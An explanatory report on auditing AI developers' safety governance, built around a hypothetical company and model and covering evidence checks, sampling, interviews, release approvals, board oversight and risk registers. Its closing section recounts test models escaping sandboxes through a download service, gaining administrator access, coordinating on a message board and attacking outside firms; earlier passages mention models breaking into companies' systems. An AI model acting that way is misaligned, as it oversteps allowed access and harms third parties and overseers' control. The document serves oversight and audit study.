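ISO's draft suggests checking whether a document is complete, correct, consistent with related documents and up to date. The consistency check is probably the most useful at Larkspur, because someone can easily tidy one document but will struggle to tidy every document that refers to it.

Suppose the risk register's entry for the open gap is dated 20 March, but the version history shows that someone created it on 9 April, three days after launch. Then the committee could not have read that entry on 2 April, even if its minutes suggest it did. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a clerk copying old entries into a new system, so the auditor asks before she writes a finding. She also asks for drafts, because the first version of the two-page board paper might have mentioned the gap, and the history would show who deleted the mention.

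The auditor should watch someone export these records from the original system, or export them herself, because a folder of PDFs has no edit history and whoever compiled it chose what to include. ISO's draft advises auditors to question the integrity of evidence that arrives from an unexpected person or in an unexpected form.

Emails and chat messages often contain what meeting minutes leave out. But Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Messages sent before staff knew about the audit are therefore likely to be the most revealing.

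If Larkspur has an internal audit unit that did good work, its old reports could save the auditor weeks. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* set mandatory practices for such units and give examples of evidence that a unit has followed them. According to the IIA's *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS*, the current standards took effect in January 2025, and a unit must have an outside assessment every five years. The auditor should ask to see the latest assessment.

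### How many records to check

Suppose Larkspur requires a second engineer to sign off every change to Heron's safety filters, and its engineers made 4,000 changes last year. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds a sign-off for every one. If 5% of all the changes had lacked a sign-off, the chance of drawing such a clean sample would have been

0.95^59 ≈ 0.049.

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. Out of 4,000 changes, that could still mean as many as 200 or so unapproved changes to a filter that is supposed to stop people from making weapons. To lower the limit to 1%, she would need 299 clean records.

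Release approvals are much rarer. Larkspur has made only eight, so the auditor can check them all and know exactly how many were late. But even if none were, she can't be confident that the ninth will be on time. If she treats the eight as a sample of how Larkspur behaves, finding no late approvals rules out only failure rates above about 31% (0.688^8 ≈ 0.05). Counting records will never provide much assurance about the decisions that matter most, so she has to study each case closely.

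The calculation also assumes the auditor sampled from the right list. If she picks 59 files from the folder of sign-offs, all 59 will show an approval, because a change that nobody approved leaves no file there. She has to sample changes from the server log and look for the approval of each one.

A random sample may easily miss the few changes that could do the most damage. ISO's draft also allows auditors to choose cases by judgement, using what they know about the risks, but notes that they then can't calculate how uncertain the result is. The auditor can do both, as long as she keeps the two samples separate. After the 59 random changes, she might check every change from the week before Heron's launch and every change by an engineer who is allowed to skip the approval step.

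Even a perfect sample covers only the past. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling people's conversations with AI models "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Sign-offs have the same limit, and they also don't show whether the second engineer read the change before approving it. The auditor can find that out only by asking or watching.

### Asking about the last real case

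ISO recommends interviewing people at the appropriate levels and jobs. For Heron, that means the chief executive, the committee, the testers, the reviewer who objected, her manager, and the engineer who switched the model on. Senior people can explain why they made a decision, but junior people are more likely to know whether anyone carried it out.

Former employees are also worth finding, because they no longer need to please their manager. However, some will have outdated knowledge, some will bear a grudge, and others will worry about agreements they signed on leaving. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. An auditor should ask Larkspur whether it has made a similar promise, and get written confirmation that former staff may talk to her.

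Under ISO's draft, the company appoints guides who help the auditor identify people to interview. Larkspur's guide will know who does what, but can also steer the auditor towards people whose answers make the company look good. She would do better to choose interviewees from the edit histories and meeting invitations, and have the guide handle only the logistics.

An auditor can ask a manager about the last time someone objected to a release. If she asks only what happens when someone objects, he will probably describe the policy rather than an actual event. She can then ask who raised the objection, what he did that day, whom he told, what they replied, and whether he can show her the message. A made-up account is hard to keep consistent at this level of detail, and an honest one usually leads to more records. If the manager can't remember a single objection in two years of launches, the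 auditor should find out whether his team agrees.

### How many people to ask

Suppose five of Larkspur's 200 employees know that a manager suppressed a safety concern, and the auditor interviews thirty employees at random. The chance that she misses all five is

(170 × 169 × 168 × 167 × 166) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.44,

so she has about a 56% chance of meeting at least one. But meeting someone who knows is not enough. If each of them would tell her only half the time, her chance of hearing about the concern falls to about 32%. Thirty interviews are a lot of work, and about two times in three she would leave without learning of it.

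She can improve her chances in several ways:

| What the auditor does | Share of those who know who would tell her | Chance that she hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews 30 people at random | Half | 32% |
| Interviews 30 people at random, with better confidentiality | Nine in ten | 52% |
| Interviews 60 people at random | Half | 56% |
| Interviews 30 of the 40 people closest to the release | Half | 91% |
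| Gets an anonymous survey answer from all 200 | Half | 97% |

Making people feel safe to talk helps almost as much as doubling the number of interviews, and it probably costs less. Choosing the right people helps even more, but the 91% figure assumes that all five are among the forty she picked. If the concern was suppressed in another department, she won't hear about it. So she should spend most of her interviews on people close to the riskiest decisions and a few on people chosen at random from everywhere else.

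The survey figure is too high because it is calculated as if each person decides independently whether to speak. Homewood and colleagues describe reasons for silence that a whole team may share: an unspoken agreement to say nothing, a financial interest in a launch, fear of retaliation, or doubt that speaking up would change anything. If the five are equally likely to all speak or all stay silent, the survey's chance drops from 97% to 50%, and that of the thirty random interviews to 28%.

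Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. None of this will work if a company guide sits in on the interviews. Under ISO's draft, a guide's duties can include witnessing the audit on the company's behalf, so the auditor should insist on interviewing people alone.

Confidentiality is also harder to protect when few people know a secret. If only five people know about the suppressed concern, a report that quotes "a member of the safeguards team" may identify the source to the manager. The auditor can protect her source by using the interview only as a lead. Once she knows roughly when the concern arose, she can request all of the team's messages from that month and base the finding on those. She should also interview people who don't know about the concern, so that the list of interviewees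 doesn't reveal the source.

### Coached answers and leading questions

Larkspur's lawyers will probably brief staff before the auditor arrives, which can be entirely proper. Homewood and colleagues want companies to tell employees what they should share with reviewers, since people who are unsure of the rules tend to say less. But staff could also learn from the briefing to answer only exactly what they are asked.

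The auditor can ask to see any material used to brief interviewees. She can also listen for an unusual phrase that several people repeat, which may be a sign of coaching, although they may just have taken the same training course. Her best protection is to ask about particular events, because a briefing can't cover everything that happened on a given day. It also helps to hold the interviews about a decision on the same day, before the people who worked on it have time to compare notes.

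The auditor can distort the answers as well. Asking a reviewer "So your manager ignored your objection?" encourages her to agree, so an open question such as "What happened next?" is better. An auditor who has already found one late signature may start to treat everything people tell her as evidence of carelessness. One who has spent months among the staff may accept their excuses too readily, which is part of Chiodo and Edwards's concern about embedded evaluators.

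ISO advises auditors to choose the type of question carefully and to review a summary of the interview with the interviewee afterwards. The review catches misunderstandings but not bad questions. A second auditor could read the notes without knowing what the first suspects, and see whether she reaches the same conclusion.

### Watching the work

People often leave things out of an interview because they no longer notice them, but a walkthrough can reveal them. The auditor sits beside a tester, asks her to open Heron's results as she did in March, and then follows the results to the researcher, the committee and the chief executive. The auditor might discover that the official form can't hold the full results, so the testers have got used to posting them in a chat group that the researcher sometimes forgets to read.

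ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recommends in *six steps to an effective walkthrough* that auditors talk to people while they do the work, and warns that emailing a generic checklist may achieve little. It also advises against leaving walkthroughs until the main fieldwork begins, because by then auditors can no longer see how controls operated during the period under audit. At Larkspur, the auditor would learn more by following the next model through its release than by reconstructing Heron's release months later.

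People are more careful when someone is watching, so a walkthrough tends to show the procedure at its best. The auditor can reduce this effect by choosing the case herself, preferably one with a tight deadline. If the procedure fails even while she watches, it has serious flaws, but if it works, it may still fail when staff are rushed and unobserved.

Homewood and colleagues also list sitting in on meetings and unplanned conversations among a reviewer's sources. If Larkspur's committee has its real arguments before the meeting, the auditor will see a calm discussion and learn little about the disagreement. But she can take her own notes and compare them with the official minutes a week later. If the minutes omit a director's hard question, she has reason to think that other minutes in the archive may have similar gaps.

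### People or files

Chiodo claims that auditors need people more than files, which is true at the start of an audit. Larkspur could hand over a million documents in an afternoon, and only its employees could tell the auditor which twenty matter. But it would be a mistake to base the findings on what people say, because they forget, protect their friends and remember their own part as better than it was, while a message from 2 April still contains what its author wrote that day.

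The strongest findings come from sources that could have contradicted each other. Suppose a reviewer says that she objected to a launch, and her manager says that he told the committee about her objection. The auditor finds the reviewer's email but no message from the manager to anyone on the committee, and two committee members say separately that they never heard of the objection. The manager may have mentioned it in a corridor, but his account now looks doubtful.

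Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence if they share an origin. The minutes, the board paper and the chief executive's recollection might all match because all three rely on one person's summary. The auditor would learn more by comparing that summary with the raw test results, or by asking an outside testing firm whether it did the work that Larkspur describes.

A company determined to deceive the auditor can still get around most of these checks. Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for people who use them, to catch deliberate concealment.

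## Whether an auditor can test release approvals and board oversight

The release of Heron left a clearer trail than most decisions at Larkspur. The chief executive signed the approval on a specific date after receiving specific papers, and the servers recorded when people could first use the model. An auditor can therefore test a release approval quite rigorously, but it is harder to tell whether proper approval makes a release any safer.

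### Finding every release

Larkspur's folder of release approvals contains eight documents. The auditor starts from the server logs instead and lists every time a new or altered model became available to anyone. Suppose she counts fourteen: the eight launches, three models that staff began using before launch, two updates that made a launched model much more capable, and a preview for one large customer.

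Whether Larkspur broke its rules on the other six occasions depends on what its framework counts as a release. If the framework covers only public launches, the auditor has no nonconformity to record, though she can still report a weakness in the framework's design.

Internal use is the hardest kind to audit because it often begins before testing is finished. Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August risk report describes the review the company now does before its staff use a new model. The review is short, consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and relies largely on evidence from older versions of the model. Anthropic began with limited use of its most capable unreleased model, in places where it had better controls.

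Anthropic also promises in its policy to publish a risk analysis within thirty days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analyzed. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. An auditor should therefore find out when staff started using the model, as well as when the company made the determination.

### Fixing the order of events

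For Heron, the auditor builds a timeline from sources that staff would find hard to alter:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Engineers start using Heron on the company's own code | Server log |
| 2–13 March | Testers examine version 7 | Raw test results |
| 18 March | A researcher concludes that Heron has crossed the biology threshold | Edit history of the memo |
| 30 March | Engineers finish retraining Heron to handle longer tasks, which produces version 9 | Training log |
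| 2 April | The safety committee recommends release, provided engineers close the remaining gap within thirty days | Minutes and meeting invitation |
| 4 April | The chief executive approves the release of "Heron" | Signing software |
| 6 April | Customers get version 9 | Server log |
| 9 April | The last cyberattack test, which has overrun, finishes | Raw test results |
| 20 April | The board reads a two-page paper | Board portal |
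| 5 May | Engineers close the gap | Code history |

The last cyberattack test finished five days after the chief executive signed. Even if the result was reassuring, the approval process had a serious weakness, because a bad result would have arrived after customers had been using Heron for three days. Larkspur might reply that preliminary results were good enough, which is fair if the framework allows them and the chief executive knew they were preliminary. To check, the auditor needs the email sent to the chief executive, with its attachments, because the folder may now contain a final report that someone added later.

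The testers also examined a different model from the one customers got. The auditor can confirm this by comparing the two models' hashes. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a model's files, and it changes if even one weight changes. But different hashes don't show whether the difference matters. Engineers make small changes all the time, and nobody could repeat two weeks of tests after each one. So she asks whether a qualified person decided before launch that version 9 needed no new tests, and why. Saying that the model was just retrained for longer tasks is a poor reason to skip the tests, since planning an attack is also a long task. If nobody made the decision, she can have the testers repeat a sample of the March tests on version 9.

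An auditor should also look at how strong the evidence was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 judgment about how far its models could automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. An auditor who checked only dates and signatures would find nothing wrong with such a survey. A decision-maker might want to know how the company chose the 16 employees and whether any of them disagreed.

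### Authority, dissent and conditions

The auditor next checks that the person who signed had the authority to do so. If a deputy signed, she looks for a delegation dated before the approval. She also lists every exception Larkspur has made to its release procedure, with who allowed it and why, because a company that uses its emergency route for half its launches is not in practice following the procedure it published.

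The papers given to the decision-maker should show any dissent. Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the company's August risk report for omissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model found that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise one of the risk ratings. Such disagreement is healthy, but an auditor would want evidence that the chief executive had read both arguments before approving the report.

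The condition on Heron's release is ambiguous because it doesn't say when the thirty days begin. They end on 2 May if counted from the committee's recommendation, 4 May if counted from the signature, and 6 May if counted from the launch. The engineers closed the gap on 5 May, so they met the deadline only if the count starts at the launch. The auditor should report the vague wording and then ask who confirmed the repair. If the engineer who wrote the fix also marked it as finished, she can ask the reviewer who found the gap to test for it again. She should also ask what would have happened if the engineers had failed to close the gap, because the condition was barely binding unless someone had a duty to withdraw Heron.

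A decision to hold a model back needs the same scrutiny. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay so that Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to one model, which Amodei may extend if he is not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. An auditor would establish which models the decision covers, whether employees may keep using them, and what evidence would be enough to end the delay.

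### Who approves a release

The developers' published frameworks differ in how clearly they assign these decisions. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026. It uses the versions in METR's December 2025 comparison for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the February 2025 framework for Microsoft.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
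|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report in one situation; otherwise they hear afterwards |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, which can reverse a decision |
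| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | General board oversight, with no specific power over releases |

OpenAI's approval process is the easiest to test. An auditor can compare the advisory group's recommendation with the chief executive's decision. Where they differ, the auditor can look for the reasons and check whether the directors knew about the disagreement. A record of how often executives override the group would be good evidence of how much weight they give to safety advice.

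The auditor at Google DeepMind would first have to ask who makes up the governance function. If its membership varied between launches, she could not say whether the right people had approved any of them.

To test a release approval at Anthropic, an auditor would need the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval of that deployment. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each launch, so a model may come out between reports. The same officer also decides how to interpret the Responsible Scaling Policy, so one person could interpret a rule generously and then approve a release under it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

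Anthropic's board and Trust have to approve a risk report only when *marginal risk analysis* plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. If the chief executive and the officer do, they control whether the board and Trust get a vote. An auditor could test whether the role was major by reading the full risk report and asking whether its conclusion would hold without the comparison to competitors.

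### Whether the board could have stopped it

Larkspur's directors read about Heron two weeks after customers got it. They could have ordered its withdrawal, but by then customers had built products on it, and anyone who wanted to use it for harm had already had two weeks to do so. The auditor would report that the board reviews releases but doesn't control them. To find out whether a board could do more, she has to check who the directors are, what they read, how much time they have and what they can order.

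OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee on its board in May 2024. The committee's members included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to oversee. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced at the same time that the committee would receive briefings on the safety tests for major models and could delay a release.

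The attorneys general of Delaware and California made these arrangements firmer in October 2025. OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit, needed them not to oppose its plan to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a mission as well as profit. In return it accepted several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.
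- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend the company's board meetings and see the directors' papers.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

These are unusually good criteria for an auditor because OpenAI can't drop them as easily as it can revise its framework, and the second lets the committee disagree with the framework. The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. When OpenAI accepted the conditions, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board.

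A committee that has never halted a release may have seen only safe models, or it may be too timid to stop one. The auditor can look for smaller signs of influence, such as a request for another test, a launch date that moved by a week, or a question that management had to return to answer. She can also ask for a rehearsal in which the chair decides the evening before a launch to stop it, to see whom the chair would call and whether that person would obey.

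Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Because directors can replace a chief executive, choosing them gives the trustees considerable but slow influence. It does not let the trustees veto an ordinary release. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

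The Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web reported that it had not requested one when Anthropic published its August report. Mowshowitz thought it should, at least for the next report. An auditor who read the Trust's minutes might find a good reason for not requesting a review, or find that the trustees never discussed it.

Anthropic's directors may also form their view of a risk report before they see an outside reviewer's criticism of it. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the officer share an ordinary risk report "promptly" with the board and the Trust after approving it. Any outside reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has thirty days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes to have these reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, but does not yet require it.

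Directors also depend on what management knows. When Anthropic published its first risk report in February, its bioweapons filters had been off for contractors for about nine months, and the company had not noticed. It has since raised the report's assessment of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports. Directors could have read the whole report in February without knowing to ask about the filters. Board committees, which the White House accord also relies on, can't correct a problem that nobody has reported to them.

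### When a correct signature helps

A signature prevents harm only if the tests reveal the danger, the result reaches the decision-maker in time, and the decision-maker acts on it. Suppose tests reveal a dangerous model half the time, the result arrives in time in four cases out of five, and an executive who sees it stops the release 40% of the time. The process then stops

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16%

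of dangerous models. If auditors made sure that results always arrived in time, the figure would rise to 20%. With the original delays, better tests that revealed the danger 80% of the time would raise it to about 26%, and an executive who always acted on bad news would raise it to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the order of events may well be the easiest part to fix and the least valuable.

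Weak tests are a real problem, and even perfect paperwork does not make up for them. After its models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Four disputed or admitted lapses show how much the value of a correct approval can vary.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such tests, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that it had not approved these. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, reports that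 OpenAI's independent directors learned of the tests when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned the tests.

An auditor who compared Bing's server logs with the joint board's approvals would have quickly found the unapproved test. An auditor with access only to OpenAI might have missed it, because the test ran on Microsoft's product. Approval might not have made users safer. Microsoft has said that reviewers approved the wider launch in early 2023, yet the version of Bing they approved still insulted and threatened people. The lapse probably did more harm to oversight, because the directors could not oversee a safety process when they didn't know that someone had skipped it.

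In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and published where it had fallen short. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to show, as the policy required, that a model was still safely below a dangerous threshold.

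Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It extended the three-month interval to six, partly because rushing made the tests worse, and began tracking the missing techniques. No outsider has published a check of Anthropic's judgment about the risk.

A conventional auditor would have found the late tests first, because dates are easy to compare. The lateness was the least important problem, and Anthropic's explanation that the extra days produced better tests is plausible. The missing techniques mattered much more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, and even an approval signed on time would then have been falsely reassuring. To notice the missing techniques, the audit team would have needed someone who knew how to test a model.

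Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon offered it free to the public. It did not publish a model card until mid-April, and the first version of the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Critics accused Google of breaking promises to governments about reporting on new models. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it was keeping its commitments.

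The public could see that the model card was late. An auditor with access could have settled the more important question of whether the tests were finished by 25 March, and who had read the results. The auditor would also have asked who decided to call a publicly available model experimental, and whether any rule limited the use of that label. If the tests were complete, publishing the card earlier would not have made the model safer, though outsiders could have looked for mistakes three weeks sooner. If not, Google was able to release the model without the evidence it needed because it had labelled the model "experimental".

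The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken a California law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

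Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had explained in the safety report released with the model that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said the model lacked this ability, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

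An auditor would look for when someone at OpenAI first wrote down this reading of the rule. If it was before the cybersecurity result came in, OpenAI was probably interpreting its framework in good faith. If it was afterwards, the company had in effect changed the rule to fit the model, and she would ask whether the advisory group knew it was approving a change. She would also need to find out which document the law applies to. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its better-known safety policy as voluntary.

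The approval could have made more difference to safety in this case than in the other three, because a stricter reading of the rule would have required OpenAI to add protections against a model that works against its own developer. The dispute is about what the rule meant. OpenAI says the model went through the full approval process, so an auditor who checked only that each person had signed in the right order would have passed the release without considering that question.

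## Whether an auditor can find what a risk register leaves out

Larkspur's safety committee could weigh only the dangers it knew about. The risk register is supposed to list those dangers, so the people who approve a release may never hear about a scenario it omits. An auditor can check forty entries line by line and still not learn about a risk that nobody recorded.

### An entry that an auditor can test

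When the committee met on 2 April, its entry for the gap in Heron's biology filter should have looked something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Someone with an undergraduate science degree uses Heron to make a pathogen that spreads |
| Cause | A known way around the biology filter is still open |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, who can suspend access to Heron |
| Likelihood | 0.01% a year according to one specialist, 1% according to another |
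| Severity | As many as a million deaths |
| Internal controls | A reviewer retests the filter before each new version launches; a second engineer approves every change to it; staff read flagged conversations daily |
| Evidence | The review team's report of 27 March, on version 7; no tests yet on version 9 |
| Trigger for review | A new version, a new way around the filter, or a real attempt by a user; otherwise 1 May |

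A director who got as far as the evidence row would have seen that nobody had tested the version customers were about to get.

The auditor can test each entry in the register, for example by asking its owner to describe the risk from memory. Some owners don't know an entry is theirs until an auditor contacts them. She also needs to check how hard the testers tried to make the model fail. In an example from Galdon Clavell and colleagues, an early version of GPT-4 never revealed email addresses from its context when the prompt contained no example of a leak. With one example it revealed them in 51% of trials, and with three it did so in 84%. A register entry citing only the first result would have been accurate but would have badly understated the risk.

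The trigger for reopening a risk register entry is easy to neglect because nothing happens when people ignore it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used to give models open internet access during cybersecurity tests because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved, and in July 2026 some models used the access to target real people. A rule to reopen the entry whenever a model was clearly better at hacking could have prompted another review.

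### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many registers reduce the likelihood and severity rows to a single score. Suppose Larkspur has extended its severity scale, which used to stop at one death, so that three means one to ten deaths and five means more than a thousand. The scores still go wrong:

| Risk | Chance a year | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood × severity | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
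| Pathogen made with Heron's help | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5,000 |
| Wrong doses from a medical chatbot | 30% | 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.6 |

The chatbot scores more than twice as high as the pathogen, although the pathogen's expected toll is over 8,000 times as large. The ratings only rank outcomes, but multiplying them treats a five as five-thirds of a three. Here, a five stands for 500,000 times as many deaths as a three.

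The lowest likelihood rating also covers everything below 1%. If a new safeguard cut the chance of the pathogen from 0.9% to 0.001%, the score would stay at five, and a manager who works from scores would see no reason to pay for it. The score doesn't show that the specialists disagree, either. Their estimates average about 0.5%, almost entirely because of the pessimist's estimate, so the auditor should find out what the pessimist knows.

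Scoring risks one at a time also hides the total. If Larkspur has forty independent catastrophic scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance a year, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%.

Every entry in a risk register could have an acceptable score and a valid signature while the company runs a nearly one-in-five risk of catastrophe each year. The auditor can add up the estimates, but she often has no limit to compare the total with. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe".

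### Where to look for missing risks

A company can follow a certified process for identifying risks and still miss many of them. The same study of frameworks scored most developers near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because those developers concentrate on categories chosen in advance.

An auditor can start with the register's edit history, which takes little effort to check. If it shows that an entry was deleted, or that a frightening scenario was merged into a bland one called "misuse", the auditor can ask who made the change and why.

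She can then compare the register with outside lists. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 published classifications of AI risk, and report that the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on many such documents, contains more than 1,700 risks. Most of these risks have nothing to do with mass casualties, so she would pick out the severe ones and ask Larkspur to show where each appears in the register or explain its absence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, companies should also look for others.

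Broad headings make this comparison too easy to pass. Larkspur could claim that an entry called "cyberattacks" covers the subject. Irregular, a security company that builds tests for Anthropic, distinguishes AI agents that an attacker hijacks from agents that act as attackers themselves. If Larkspur's entry considers only human attackers, its safeguards probably monitor customers but not the company's own tests.

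Structured hazard analysis can find scenarios that nobody has listed. In one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers draw a diagram of who controls what. For each action, they ask what would happen if somebody failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. For example, an engineer who is supposed to cut a test machine off from the internet might forget, or might also cut off the monitoring system, so that nobody gets its alerts. She might act after the model has started work, or reopen the connection to install software and leave it open. Each of these is a candidate for the register, and the team could find them all in an afternoon, before any accident. But the analysis covers only what is on the diagram, so if Larkspur hires another company to run its tests and leaves that company's machines off, it will miss any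 hazards that involve them.

Incident records are useful because they include events that people at the company failed to imagine. The auditor can check whether each of last year's incidents, including those that did no harm, led to a new or revised entry in the register. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit with an AI provider, and others later tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

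Finally, the auditor can ask people which accidents they worry about. She should have them write down their answers before they see the register, because people who have read a list of forty scenarios tend to discuss only those. The engineers who set up test machines are worth asking, even if their managers consider the work routine. She can also ask outside specialists to write their own list without seeing Larkspur's.

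### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

An auditor can estimate how many scenarios are missing from both the risk register and an independent list by checking how many appear on both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose Larkspur's register has 40 scenarios, the specialists' list has 30, and 20 appear on both. The specialists therefore found half of what was in the register. If they also found half of everything there is to find, their 30 scenarios are half the total:

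(40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different scenarios between them, so about 10 are on neither.

The estimate is rough even when the lists are independent. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 50 to 70 scenarios, so between 0 and 20 could be missing from both lists. The estimate also depends on which scenarios the auditor treats as the same. If the auditor decides that five of the 20 matches are different risks, the estimated total rises to 80 and the number missing to 25.

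A more serious problem is that the specialists and Larkspur's staff have probably read the same papers and been to the same conferences. Suppose there are really 75 scenarios. Of these, 25 are familiar, and each list includes 80% of them. The other 50 are obscure; the register includes 40% of those and the specialists' list 20%. If each list finds its scenarios independently within the two groups, the expected results are:

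| | Register | Specialists | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 familiar scenarios | 20 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 50 obscure scenarios | 20 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

The auditor would see the same 40, 30 and 20 as before and estimate that 10 scenarios were missing, when the true number was 25. Shared reading inflates the overlap, which makes the register look more complete than it is. (If the specialists saw the register first and tried to avoid repeating it, the error would go the other way.)

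The method cannot count scenarios that neither group could have imagined. It also weights every scenario equally, so the ten missing ones might be trivial, or one might be worse than everything in the register. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the company needs to keep looking, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that the register covers the serious risks. The ten scenarios that the specialists found and Larkspur had missed are probably more useful than the estimate, since somebody can start work on them the next day.

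### When models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real parties outside the tests. In hindsight, connecting a test environment to the internet seems an obvious risk to list in a risk register. The published accounts contain much more about the safeguards than about whether anyone had listed that risk.

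OpenAI had clearly considered the risk of agents reaching the internet, since its technical report describes network controls intended to address "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity", among other risks. But it allowed agents to use an internal service for downloading software, and the agents found flaws in that service that let them reach the internet.

There were warnings for two months. On 8 May an agent tried to break through the download service and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The download service crashed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level access to it. The responders made repairs and let the tests resume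 on 7 July, but the response leaders did not know the significance of a message board where the agents had been sharing discoveries. On 8 July agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

If someone had reopened a register entry after each warning, the entry might have brought these facts together. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But a register may not have helped if the team that saw the problem in May never told the people responding in July.

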